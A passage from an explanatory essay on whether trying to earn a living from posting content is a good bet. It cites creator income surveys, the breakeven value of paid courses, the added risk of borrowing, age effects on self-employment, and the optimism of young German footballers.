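| A student who loses $20,000 by graduating a year late | $20,000 | 1 in 4 |

Most people who earn money from posting seem to risk fairly little. Net Influencer describes a 2026 survey of 5,055 creators by the marketing company CreatorIQ. In it, 67% earned less than $10,000 a year from their content, but 62% said it was not their main source of income. A hobbyist who would otherwise have watched television loses almost nothing if nobody watches her videos, and if she enjoys making them, she may not need any chance of a large payoff.

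To be worth its price, a $1,500 course would have to raise the chance of success by about 1.9 percentage points, which would almost triple a chance of 1 in 100. The seller is paid whether or not the course improves the odds that much.

The main argument for trying is that a person can limit her loss by stopping. Borrowing weakens this argument because she still has to repay the loan after she stops posting. People with no savings also have reason to refuse a bet that would suit someone richer, even if the average result is a gain, because an ordinary failure could leave them unable to pay their rent.

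Dillon and Stanton found that the gains from trying self-employment shrink with age, because older people have fewer working years left in which to use what they learn. This is a good reason to start posting at 18, but not a strong reason to leave school to do it, since a student can learn much the same by posting in the evenings. Those with the most to lose may also be the most hopeful. Among the German footballers, boys at the least academic secondary schools rated their chances at 2.8 on average, compared with 2.6 for those at the most academic ones. The difference is small, and some of the boys at the least academic schools may have been better players, but they probably also had fewer good alternatives if football did not work out.
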